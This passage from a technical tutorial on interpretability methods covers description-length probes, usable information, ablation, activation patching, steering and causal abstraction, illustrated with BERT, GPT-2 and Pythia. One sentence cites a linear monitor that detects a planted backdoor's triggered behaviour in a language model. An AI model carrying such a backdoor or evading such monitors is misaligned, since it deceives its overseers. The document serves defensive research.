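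The online code pays for the probe indirectly. Alice sends the first block of labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they run out of labels. If the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$ and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels } t_i{+}1 \text{ to } t_{i+1} \mid \text{activations})$$

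For example, we can encode 1,000 singular and plural labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. With a probe that learns quickly, the later blocks might take 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 50 + 40 + 60 = 250 bits. With one that learns slowly, they might take 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 bits per label, for a total of 655 bits. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels, and an ordinary probing experiment would measure only that accuracy.

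The variational code pays for the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far training moved the weights from $\alpha$, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels $y_i$ given the activations $h_i$. Weights whose exact values don't matter take few bits to send.

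Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with an MLP that has two hidden layers:

| Activations | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

With the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while the codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Encoding the 950,028 labels without a model would take about 5.2 million bits, about 53 times as many as with the first layer's activations. The variational code also removed hidden units that the probe didn't need. Each of the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units.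 With activations from the model's first layer, the code kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Codelength also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second part-of-speech dataset, first-layer accuracy was 97.8 percent for the trained network and 95.7 percent for the untrained one, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. One exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code on the second layer was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits compared with 56.8), although the online code was shorter for the trained one. The online code is easier to start with because it needs only an ordinary probe and several training runs.

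A short code shows that a property is easy to read, but not why. Voita and Titov's codes for parts of speech are shortest at ELMo's first layer, but Hewitt and Liang suspected that word identity makes the task easy there. Description length does not remove that confound, so the words-only baseline is still necessary.

Recent work mostly applies the method to other questions. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes to evaluate explanations that highlight parts of a text, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same set-up. Barez and colleagues recommend the method for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

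### Usable information

Usable information, the uncertainty that a given family of predictors can remove, has a formal definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. For a family $\mathcal{V}$, an activation $R$ and a property $T$, it is

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T) = H_\mathcal{V}(T) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R)$$

$H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach with the activation as input, and $H_\mathcal{V}(T)$ is the lowest that any can reach without it. The family must include predictors that ignore the activation, so that the difference $H_\mathcal{V}(T) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R)$ is never negative.

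The two-unit layer described earlier carries 1 bit about a property of which linear readouts can use 0 bits. That property is the exclusive-or of the units' values $r_1$ and $r_2$, two independent fair bits: it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. To see why a logistic linear probe fails, let its score for "1" be $s = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + b$. The two inputs with the answer 0 are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their scores average $m = b + (w_1 + w_2)/2$. The two inputs with the answer 1 are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their scores have the same average. The cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so spreading two scores around their average can only increase it. The average cost is therefore at least

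$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + e^{m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + e^{-m}) \geq 1 \text{ bit}$$

The probe reaches 1 bit only by predicting 50 percent for every input, which it could do without the activation.

A probe with the score $2r_1 + 2r_2 - 1$ gets three of the four inputs right, for an accuracy of 75 percent. But it gives the wrong label a high probability on the fourth, so its average cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. This is one reason to report cross-entropy along with accuracy. The choice of measure can also change which probe looks best. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found a rank correlation of only 0.06 to 0.13 between selectivity based on accuracy and selectivity based on cross-entropy.

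To estimate usable information, a researcher trains a probe from the family, measures its cross-entropy on held-out examples, and subtracts that from the property's entropy. If a balanced binary property has an entropy of 1 bit and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.2 bits, the estimate is 0.8 bits. The theory also bounds the error from using a finite sample. For typical families, halving the bound takes four times as many examples, and the bound is looser for more complex families. Estimates of mutual information have no comparable guarantee for activations with thousands of dimensions.

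*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the idea of usable information to compare representations. It includes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what the activation adds beyond another variable. If that variable is the word itself, the measure includes the words-only baseline. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version that scores single examples, and these scores can be negative. If two answers are equally likely beforehand and the probe gives the right one a probability of 0.2, that example scores $\log_2(0.2/0.5)$, or −1.3 bits. Low-scoring examples are worth checking for wrong labels and confounds.

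### Should a probe be simple or accurate?

Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available, whatever its size. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy. If $H(T)$ is 1 bit, a linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.6 bits, and an MLP with 0.1 bits shows that it carries at least 0.9. The MLP's bound is closer to the truth. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the information, because a probe can learn to predict the property only if the activations contain it.

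One objection to expressive probes is that they may compute a property that the network never computes. In the exclusive-or example, an MLP with two hidden units can extract the full bit by computing $\text{ReLU}(r_1 - r_2) + \text{ReLU}(r_2 - r_1)$, which is the exclusive-or, even if the network never compares $r_1$ and $r_2$. Barez and colleagues would say that the property is computable from the activation without being encoded in it. They recommend using the least expressive probe that works, unless there is a reason for a larger one.

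Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, but they also prove that if each sentence produces unique activations, those activations contain all the information in the sentence. This weakens the case for measuring mutual information, because a researcher with a perfect probe would learn about language but not about the network. They acknowledge this and urge researchers to define how easy information is to extract. Description length and usable information are attempts to do so.

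Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice of probe should depend on its purpose. To find out whether a property is predictable at all, any probe will do. To find out whether a later layer could use the property, the probe should resemble what that layer can compute. To describe how a network arranges a property, the form of the probe is the hypothesis, and success with a simpler form is more interesting. This seems the best resolution, since the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Reporting both kinds of probe also takes little extra work. If a linear probe gets 60 percent and an MLP gets 95 percent, the gap suggests that reading the property takes a non-linear step. Running the same MLP on an untrained network then helps show whether the original network's training contributed to the MLP's accuracy.

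### Positive and null results

Suppose a linear probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural from the activations at "cabinet", with 97 percent accuracy on new nouns. Guessing the majority class and probing the embedding of "cabinet" both give 50 percent, and probing an untrained network gives 60. These results support the claim that the activations at that layer encode the subject's number in a linearly readable form for phrases of that kind, and that training helped to put it there.

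A probe's success does not show that the network uses the property. Showing that takes an intervention, such as removing what the probe finds. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes decoded a property that the experimenters had injected at random into half the inputs. For some purposes, though, it is enough to know that the information is present. A monitor, for example, only needs to detect a behaviour, whatever its mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite a monitor that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model with a planted backdoor, in which a simple linear detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

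A null result is harder to interpret, because a probe can score at chance however much mutual information there is. The probe may be too simple, as with the exclusive-or, or the training set may be too small or too varied, as with Shalev Merin's digits. A null result about usable information can be much stronger, because it concerns only the stated family of probes. A researcher can support it by showing that the same kind of probe, given the same activations and number of examples, recovers a property known to be there, such as the current word. The researcher can also show that the score for the property the probe failed to find stays flat as the training set grows.

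## Changing an internal state and measuring the effect

Even if a probe reads the subject's number at "cabinet" with 97 percent accuracy, the model may not use that number to choose between "are" and "is". To test whether it does, researchers change the activation while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. Ablation overwrites the activation with a neutral value, erasure removes only the directions that carry a property, activation patching copies in an activation from another run, and steering adds a chosen direction. These methods test different things, mostly because each replaces the original activation with a different value.

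### Ablation

Suppose one unit at "cabinet" holds 10 when the subject is singular and 12 when it is plural. Later layers turn its value $h$ into the difference between the logits of "are" and "is" by computing $2.5h - 27$, which gives −2 for singular subjects and +3 for plural ones. On a plural prompt, we can overwrite the unit in several ways:

| Replacement | Value of the unit | Logit difference |
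|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | +3 |
| Zero | 0 | −27 |
| Mean over a balanced dataset | 11 | +0.5 |
| Value from a singular prompt | 10 | −2 |

Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the unit for anything. It has by far the largest effect, but most of that effect comes from removing the value of 10 that singular and plural subjects have in common. Mean ablation keeps what the prompts share, so it tests whether the model needs whatever sets this prompt apart from the average. However, it sets the unit to 11, a value that no sentence in the dataset produces. Resampling uses the value from another input, so it tests only the difference between the two inputs. If they form a minimal pair, that difference is the subject's number and whatever follows from it.

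Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend replacing an activation with one from a matched prompt, rather than ablating it, in most situations. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to identify the language, the landmark and the kind of fact required, and ablation can disrupt any of these. Substituting an activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, notes that zero ablation remains an option when no matched prompt exists.

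### Erasing a property

A property may be spread over many units that also carry other things. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore remove only what a linear probe can read:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every activation. For a single direction $w$, the new activation is $h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$. For example, $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$ give $h' = (1, -1)$, for which the probe's weighted sum is 0.
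3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe clearly beats the majority class.
4. Run the rest of the model on the cleaned activations and measure the damage.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

The last step is needed because removing directions does damage whatever they carry. Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's final layer, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. These are some of their results for words that BERT could see in the input:

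| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy: intact (%) | Random directions removed (%) | Property erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

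A probe identified the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the majority rate of 59 percent, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing part of speech lowered that accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for erasing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's word prediction relies on the part-of-speech directions. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical roles, but the evidence is much weaker because erasing random directions accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost.

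The kind of error is also evidence of what was erased. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasing the part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82 to 17 percent, while random deletion left it at 84. In the sentences that the team inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Losing the part of speech should cause this confusion between grammatical words and content words, while general damage would not obviously do so.

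The method removes only linear traces, and it may also remove properties correlated with the intended one. Its results are specific to the layer where the property is erased. After the team erased part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, so the later layers had largely restored it. A small effect on the output could therefore mean that the model rebuilt the property. A large effect doesn't show where the model processes the property, because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, erasing part of speech early will do harm even if the model only uses it several layers later.

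### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a matched run. For the subject's number, the procedure is:

1. Run "The keys near the cabinet" and store the activation at "cabinet" after layer 10, say. The logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 3.
2. Run "The key near the cabinet". The difference is −2.
3. Run the singular prompt again, but overwrite the activation at "cabinet" after layer 10 with the stored one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The difference is now +2.
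4. Express the change as a share of the gap between the two ordinary runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{singular}}{\text{plural} - \text{singular}} = \frac{2 + 2}{3 + 2} = 0.8$$

5. Repeat for other layers and positions, and for many pairs of prompts.

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the plural run's preference. Values outside this range are possible. Two results are known in advance. The prompts differ only in the second word, so patching the embedding of "keys" recreates the plural run and gives 1. Patching "cabinet" after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes its logits from that activation. The informative results come from the layers in between, where information about grammatical number moves from the second word's position to that of "cabinet".

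What a patch can find depends on the second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (each layer has several, working in parallel) as involved in this task. Three of them, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Patching detected at most one of these three when Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

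They also compared using ordinary replacement sentences with adding random noise to the word embeddings. In the intact model, the name movers gave 58 percent of their attention to the right name. With noise, the two names received 26 and 21 percent, and restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers' attention recovered only 49 percent of the logit difference. With a replacement sentence, the same patch recovered all of it. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism that the patch was supposed to reveal, so an ordinary sentence is better when a suitable one exists.

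### The choice of metric

The same patched run can look more or less successful depending on the measure. If "are" and "is" are the only candidates, the probability of "are" is 0.95 in the plural run and 0.12 in the singular run. Three possible patches then score as follows:

| Logit difference after the patch | Recovery in logit difference | Recovery in probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
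| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | is |
| +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | are |
| +2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | are |

If we look only at the top answer, the first patch appears to fail completely and the other two appear equally good. We could miss a state that contributes 30 percent of the effect, or give full credit to one that adds just enough to change the answer. Probability distorts the effect less here, but the distortion grows near 0 and 1. Raising the logit difference from −1 to +1 adds 46 percentage points to the probability of "are", while raising it from +3 to +5 adds only 4.

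The choice of metric can change the result of a patching experiment. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability can also hide components that push the model towards a wrong answer. Two heads in GPT-2 small push it towards the wrong name. With all the names replaced, the original right answer started with a probability of only 0.0005, so patching in either head could hardly lower it. Both heads showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability.

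Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can give false positives. Suppose a patch destroys the model's ability to choose between "are" and "is", so that both get equal logits. The difference rises from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.4, even though the patch contributed no information about plural subjects. Looking at the two logits separately and computing several metrics therefore helps, and takes little extra work once the runs are done.

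### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on plural prompts minus the average on singular ones. With $\alpha = 1$, this moves the average singular activation onto the average plural one. In the one-unit example, $v$ is 2, so $\alpha = 1$ gives a logit difference of +3. But $\alpha = 5$ sets the unit to 20 and the logit difference to +23, which no plural sentence produces. A report of a steering result should therefore give the effect at several strengths and the size of each change relative to the natural gap between the two classes.

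Steering tests whether adding a direction to an internal state can change the model's behaviour, while patching gives better evidence that the model ordinarily relies on that state. For example, the last layer always contains a direction that raises the logit of "are" relative to "is", because the model computes its logits from that layer. Adding this direction would favour "are" even in a model that ignored the subject's grammatical number. If a direction represents number more generally, adding it should also change "was" to "were" and "has" to "have", without affecting predictions that don't depend on number.

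A failure to steer, as in Xun's Pythia models, is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property, since it may read the property from another direction or at another layer. Successful steering still needs to be checked for side effects. *PatchBench* (2026), which classes steering as a form of activation patching, tests four steering methods on prompts that a model has handled badly, on similar prompts, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

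### Necessity and sufficiency

The patch in the worked example put a plural activation into a singular run. This is denoising, which tests whether the state is sufficient to bring about the plural behaviour. Noising goes the other way, by putting the singular activation into the plural run, and tests whether the state is necessary to maintain that behaviour. (By convention, the run with the behaviour of interest is "clean" and the other is "corrupted".)

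Suppose that noising lowers the logit difference only from +3 to +2. The state then appears nearly sufficient, since denoising restores 0.8 of the gap, but barely necessary, since noising removes only 0.2 of it. Both results can be right, because later layers can still get the same information by attending directly to "keys", which the patch didn't change.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, so restoring one brings it back, but corrupting one does nothing because the other still works. In an AND gate, the model needs both, so corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing. A researcher who runs only one of these tests will therefore miss components of one kind of circuit. *A Mechanistic Interpretability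 Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the two tests agreed for block 1 of a network that processes galaxy data but not for later blocks.

"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because the patched activation contains the results of all earlier layers and the rest of the singular run supplies everything else, including the information that a verb comes next. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies a stricter test to a protein model, zero-ablating everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. "Necessary" also has a narrow meaning: necessary while the rest of this model runs on this prompt.

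### Interaction between the state and the rest of the model

In the example, denoising changes the logit difference by 4 and noising by 1. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the interaction as the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

$$\text{INT} = 1 - 4 = -3$$

A negative interaction means that the state contributes less when the rest of the model is also processing a plural sentence, as with redundant copies. A positive one means that it contributes more. If the effects of the state and of everything that bypasses it simply add up, the interaction is zero and the two tests agree. In general,

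$$|\text{INT}| \leq \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, C$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the state moves between the two ordinary runs, $\delta_B$ is how far the activations that bypass it move, and $C$ is the greatest curvature of the remaining computation over the range between the runs. Halving both distances cuts the bound to a quarter.

This makes the subject's grammatical number a favourable case. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For the John and Mary task with all names replaced, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

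However, similar prompts can hide components that matter to the task. If the second prompt differs only in which name is repeated, the correlation for the John and Mary task rises to 0.919, but noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. They rank low because they help the model detect a repeated name, and both prompts contain one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow differences between prompts to explore what each component tracks, and broad ones to check that a proposed circuit is complete.

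### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components change what they do after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. This differs from redundancy, where the copies exist before the ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study by McGrath and colleagues in which self-repair made up for about 70 percent of the loss. At that rate, removing a component that adds 3 to the logit difference lowers the difference by only 0.9, so the component looks less important than it is.

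GPT-2 small has examples of both a suppressed effect and a backup. Patching one name mover into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, another head's contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and a third head went from lowering the difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But three of the four heads that Wang and colleagues had found to resemble name movers and labelled as backups had about the same effect with or without the ablation, so a negative interaction does not by itself identify a backup.

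Ablating components both separately and together can show whether they compensate for each other. If the separate effects are 0.2 and 0.3 but the joint effect is 4, each component was compensating for the other. Ablating a larger group can still have a smaller effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the John and Mary circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

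### Controls

- Patch positions that should not matter. The first "The" comes before the noun, so its activation is the same in both runs and the recovery must be exactly 0. Any other value means a bug in the code. "Near" comes after the noun and may carry its number, so a patch there tests whether the effect is specific to "cabinet".
- Patch from a prompt with the same number. An activation from "The door near the cabinet" should leave the logit difference for "The key near the cabinet" close to −2. If it rises towards 0, some of the original recovery may be damage.
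- Add random directions of equal size. Measure the length of the difference between the plural and singular activations, add many random vectors of that length, and check whether the real effect lies outside their range. This is a lenient control, since a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with any particular direction that later layers read. The difference between "key" and "door", rescaled to the same length, is a stricter one.
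- Hold out whole families of prompts, as for probes. Choose the layer, position and direction on sentences like "The keys near the cabinet", then report the effect on others, such as "The keys that the guard lost".
- Average before dividing. If a pair's ordinary runs score +0.1 and −0.1, a patch that adds 0.6 has a recovery of 3, and a few such pairs can dominate an average of ratios. Dividing the average change by the average gap avoids this.

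### What a positive result supports

If the patch at "cabinet" recovers 0.8 of the gap on new families of sentences and all the controls stay near zero, then the state mediates this behaviour on these inputs. This means the noun's number changes the activation, and that change shifts the choice between "are" and "is". This is a Level 3 claim, which a probe could not have supported.

This result does not show that the activation at "cabinet" is *the* mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to that common reading because other components may be equally sufficient and the behaviour might survive without this one. The result also does not automatically apply to questions, longer sentences or other languages.

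The patch also replaced the whole activation, so its effect could come from the subject's number or from any other property that differs between the two runs. Intervening on only a learned part of the activation can test whether that part plays the role of one variable in an algorithm. Patching or steering may also create an activation that no ordinary input produces, and the output may then change through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

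## Testing whether a state plays the role of a variable in an algorithm

Patching can show that an activation affects the output without showing what computation it is part of. To test a claim about the computation, a researcher writes down a small algorithm that could explain the network's behaviour and states which part of the network holds each variable. The researcher then checks whether changing that part affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output. If the two always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it leaves out most of the detail but its output still matches the network's after these changes. Geiger and colleagues proposed this approach in 2021, in the paper with the three-integer adding network described earlier.

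### Swapping one variable

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which asks whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use versions with shapes and faces to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. One algorithm for it has two intermediate variables:

1. Set *left* to true if a = b, and to false otherwise.
2. Set *right* to true if c = d, and to false otherwise.
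3. Answer "true" if *left* and *right* have the same value.

An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it takes on another input. Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 2, 3, so *left* is true, *right* is false, and the answer is "false". Suppose the source input is 4, 5, 6, 6, so *left* is false, *right* is true, and the answer is again "false". If we run the algorithm on the base but take *left* from the source, both variables are false and the answer becomes "true". Neither input gives that answer on its own, so a network can't pass this test by repeating the source's answer.

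Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network for the task. In a version adapted from theirs, the first layer has four units, which hold ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d) and ReLU(d − c). The first two are both 0 if a = b, and otherwise one of them is positive, so together they hold *left*. The other two hold *right* in the same way. If $p$ is the sum of the first pair of units and $q$ the sum of the second pair, the output is

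$$y = \text{ReLU}(|p - q| - 0.99(p + q))$$

and $y = 0$ means "true". On the base input the units are (0, 0, 0, 1), so $y$ is 0.01 and the answer is "false". On the source they are (0, 1, 0, 0), which also gives 0.01. Copying the first two units from the source into the base run gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Now $y$ is 0 and the answer is "true", just as in the algorithm.

In general, let $i$ be an intervention on the network $N$, $\omega(i)$ the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and $\tau$ a function that translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables. The requirement is

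$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each variable is. A *constructive* abstraction adds that information by assigning each variable its own group of units, with no overlap between groups.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. To see what a poor score looks like, suppose we have picked the wrong part of the network to hold *left*. It may have no effect on the output, or it may already hold the final answer. With the base input 1, 1, 2, 3, the results are:

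| Source | Algorithm, with *left* from the source | Part with no effect | Part that holds the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 6 | false | false | true |
| 4, 4, 6, 7 | false | false | false |
| 4, 5, 6, 6 | true | false | false |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | true | false | true |

Both wrong choices match the algorithm in two of four cases, so each has an IIA of 50 percent, and an IIA of 60 percent on this task is a weak result. The score also depends on the mix of sources. If *left* had the same value in the base and the source nine times out of ten, a part with no effect would score 90 percent.

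Interchange interventions also detect the idle unit in the adding network. This unit holds the sum of the first two integers, so it holds 9 for the input (4, 5, 6). Copying the 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6. If the network used this sum, the output would change to 9 + 3 = 12.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm they proposed compares matching phrases and combines the results up a tree. Under interchange interventions, a BERT-based network that got 88 percent of the test pairs right partly followed this algorithm, but a network that got 46 percent right did not.

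### Distributed alignment search

These tests assign whole units to variables, but training tends to spread a variable over many units. Suppose two units hold

$$u_1 = \frac{left - right}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{left + right}{\sqrt{2}}$$

with 1 for true and 0 for false. The base input above gives (0.71, 0.71) and the source gives (−0.71, 0.71). Copying $u_2$ changes nothing, and copying $u_1$ turns the whole state into the source's state, so the answer stays "false" both times. But if we rotate the state by 45 degrees, *left* and *right* become separate coordinates. We can then replace *left* alone and rotate back, which gives (0, 0). Inputs with two unequal pairs produce the same state, so the rest of the network answers "true".

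Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data:

1. Choose a layer, a variable and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable to occupy.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs, and run the algorithm with the swap to get the target answer for each pair.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two activations, copy the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, and rotate back:

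$$h' = Q^{-1}\big((I - P)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

4. Run the remaining layers from $h'$, and adjust the rotation $Q$ by gradient descent to raise the probability of the target answer.
5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

Here $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) emphasises that the network and the algorithm stay fixed. Training changes only the alignment map, which is $Q$ in this case. Standard DAS requires a manual search for $k$, according to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses the method to study how language models choose pronouns.

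The team that developed DAS found no groups of units that played the role of the algorithm's variables in a network trained on hierarchical equality. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that rotating a layer was enough to reveal the variables.

### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, not just a rotation, because researchers only need to convert the altered coordinates back into an activation. Another example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows why this is a problem. Suppose a network computes the final answer directly from the four inputs and stores it in one unit, which the output copies. A second unit holds *left*, but no later part of the network uses it.

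A map can keep *left* as its first coordinate and set its second to 1 if the two units agree and 0 if they differ. The answer is 1 exactly when *left* and *right* agree, so the second coordinate always equals *right*. On the base input, *left* is 1 and the answer is 0, so the coordinates are (1, 0). On the source, both units are 0, so the coordinates are (0, 1). Taking *left* from the source gives (0, 0). This converts back to units that differ, with *left* at 0, so the answer unit must be 1. The network then outputs "true", as the algorithm does, and the two also match on every other swap. The IIA is 100 percent even though the network never uses *left*, because the comparison of *left* and *right* happens inside the map.

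Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. Any algorithm for a task fits any network, with an IIA of 100 percent, under five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** It is possible to number all the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
- **Unique activations.** No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
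- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the network give it, with no tie.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- **A correct network.** The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

The theorem covers swaps that use values produced by some input or by an earlier swap, which are the swaps researchers perform in practice.

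To see why this holds, we can number all the inputs, with the base as number 17 and the source as number 42, for example. Each input has a unique activation, so we can give that activation a new code that repeats the input's number in every coordinate. The base becomes (17, 17) and the source becomes (42, 42). We can assign the first coordinate to *left* because an input's number identifies the input and therefore determines the value of *left*. The second coordinate is spare. Without a swap, the map converts each code back to the original activation, and the network gives the correct answer.

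Swapping *left* gives (42, 17), a code that belongs to no input, so we can choose which activation it stands for. The 42 determines *left* and the 17 determines everything else, so together they determine the algorithm's answer, which is "true". We then pick an unused activation from which the remaining layers output "true". At least one activation gives this output because every output is reachable, and small changes to that activation leave the answer the same, so a whole region of activations gives "true". The region contains uncountably many activations and there are only countably many mixed codes, so each code can have its own activation and the map stays invertible. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

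The network only has to keep inputs distinct, get ordinary inputs right and be able to produce every answer. The map contains both the lookup table and the algorithm, much as a large probe can learn a task by itself.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights give different inputs different activations with probability 1, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They also found no two identical activations among 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network. Reachability can fail in language models with large vocabularies, where some tokens may be unable to get the highest score, but this seems rare in practice.

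### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from data. To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues compared maps that use the original units, linear maps of the kind DAS learns, and non-linear maps built from reversible networks, whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs.

The first test used a network with three layers of 16 units, which answered over 99 percent of ordinary inputs correctly after training on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, IIA for *left* and *right* was substantially lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the network handles these variables early. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the variables' apparent location depended on the map. In an untrained network, the most complex map still reached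 an IIA above 80 percent.

The second test used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the same kind of task as the John and Mary sentences. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. After training, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters could do the task. But with non-linear maps, models of all four sizes had a perfect IIA before training, and the two smallest had a lower IIA after it.

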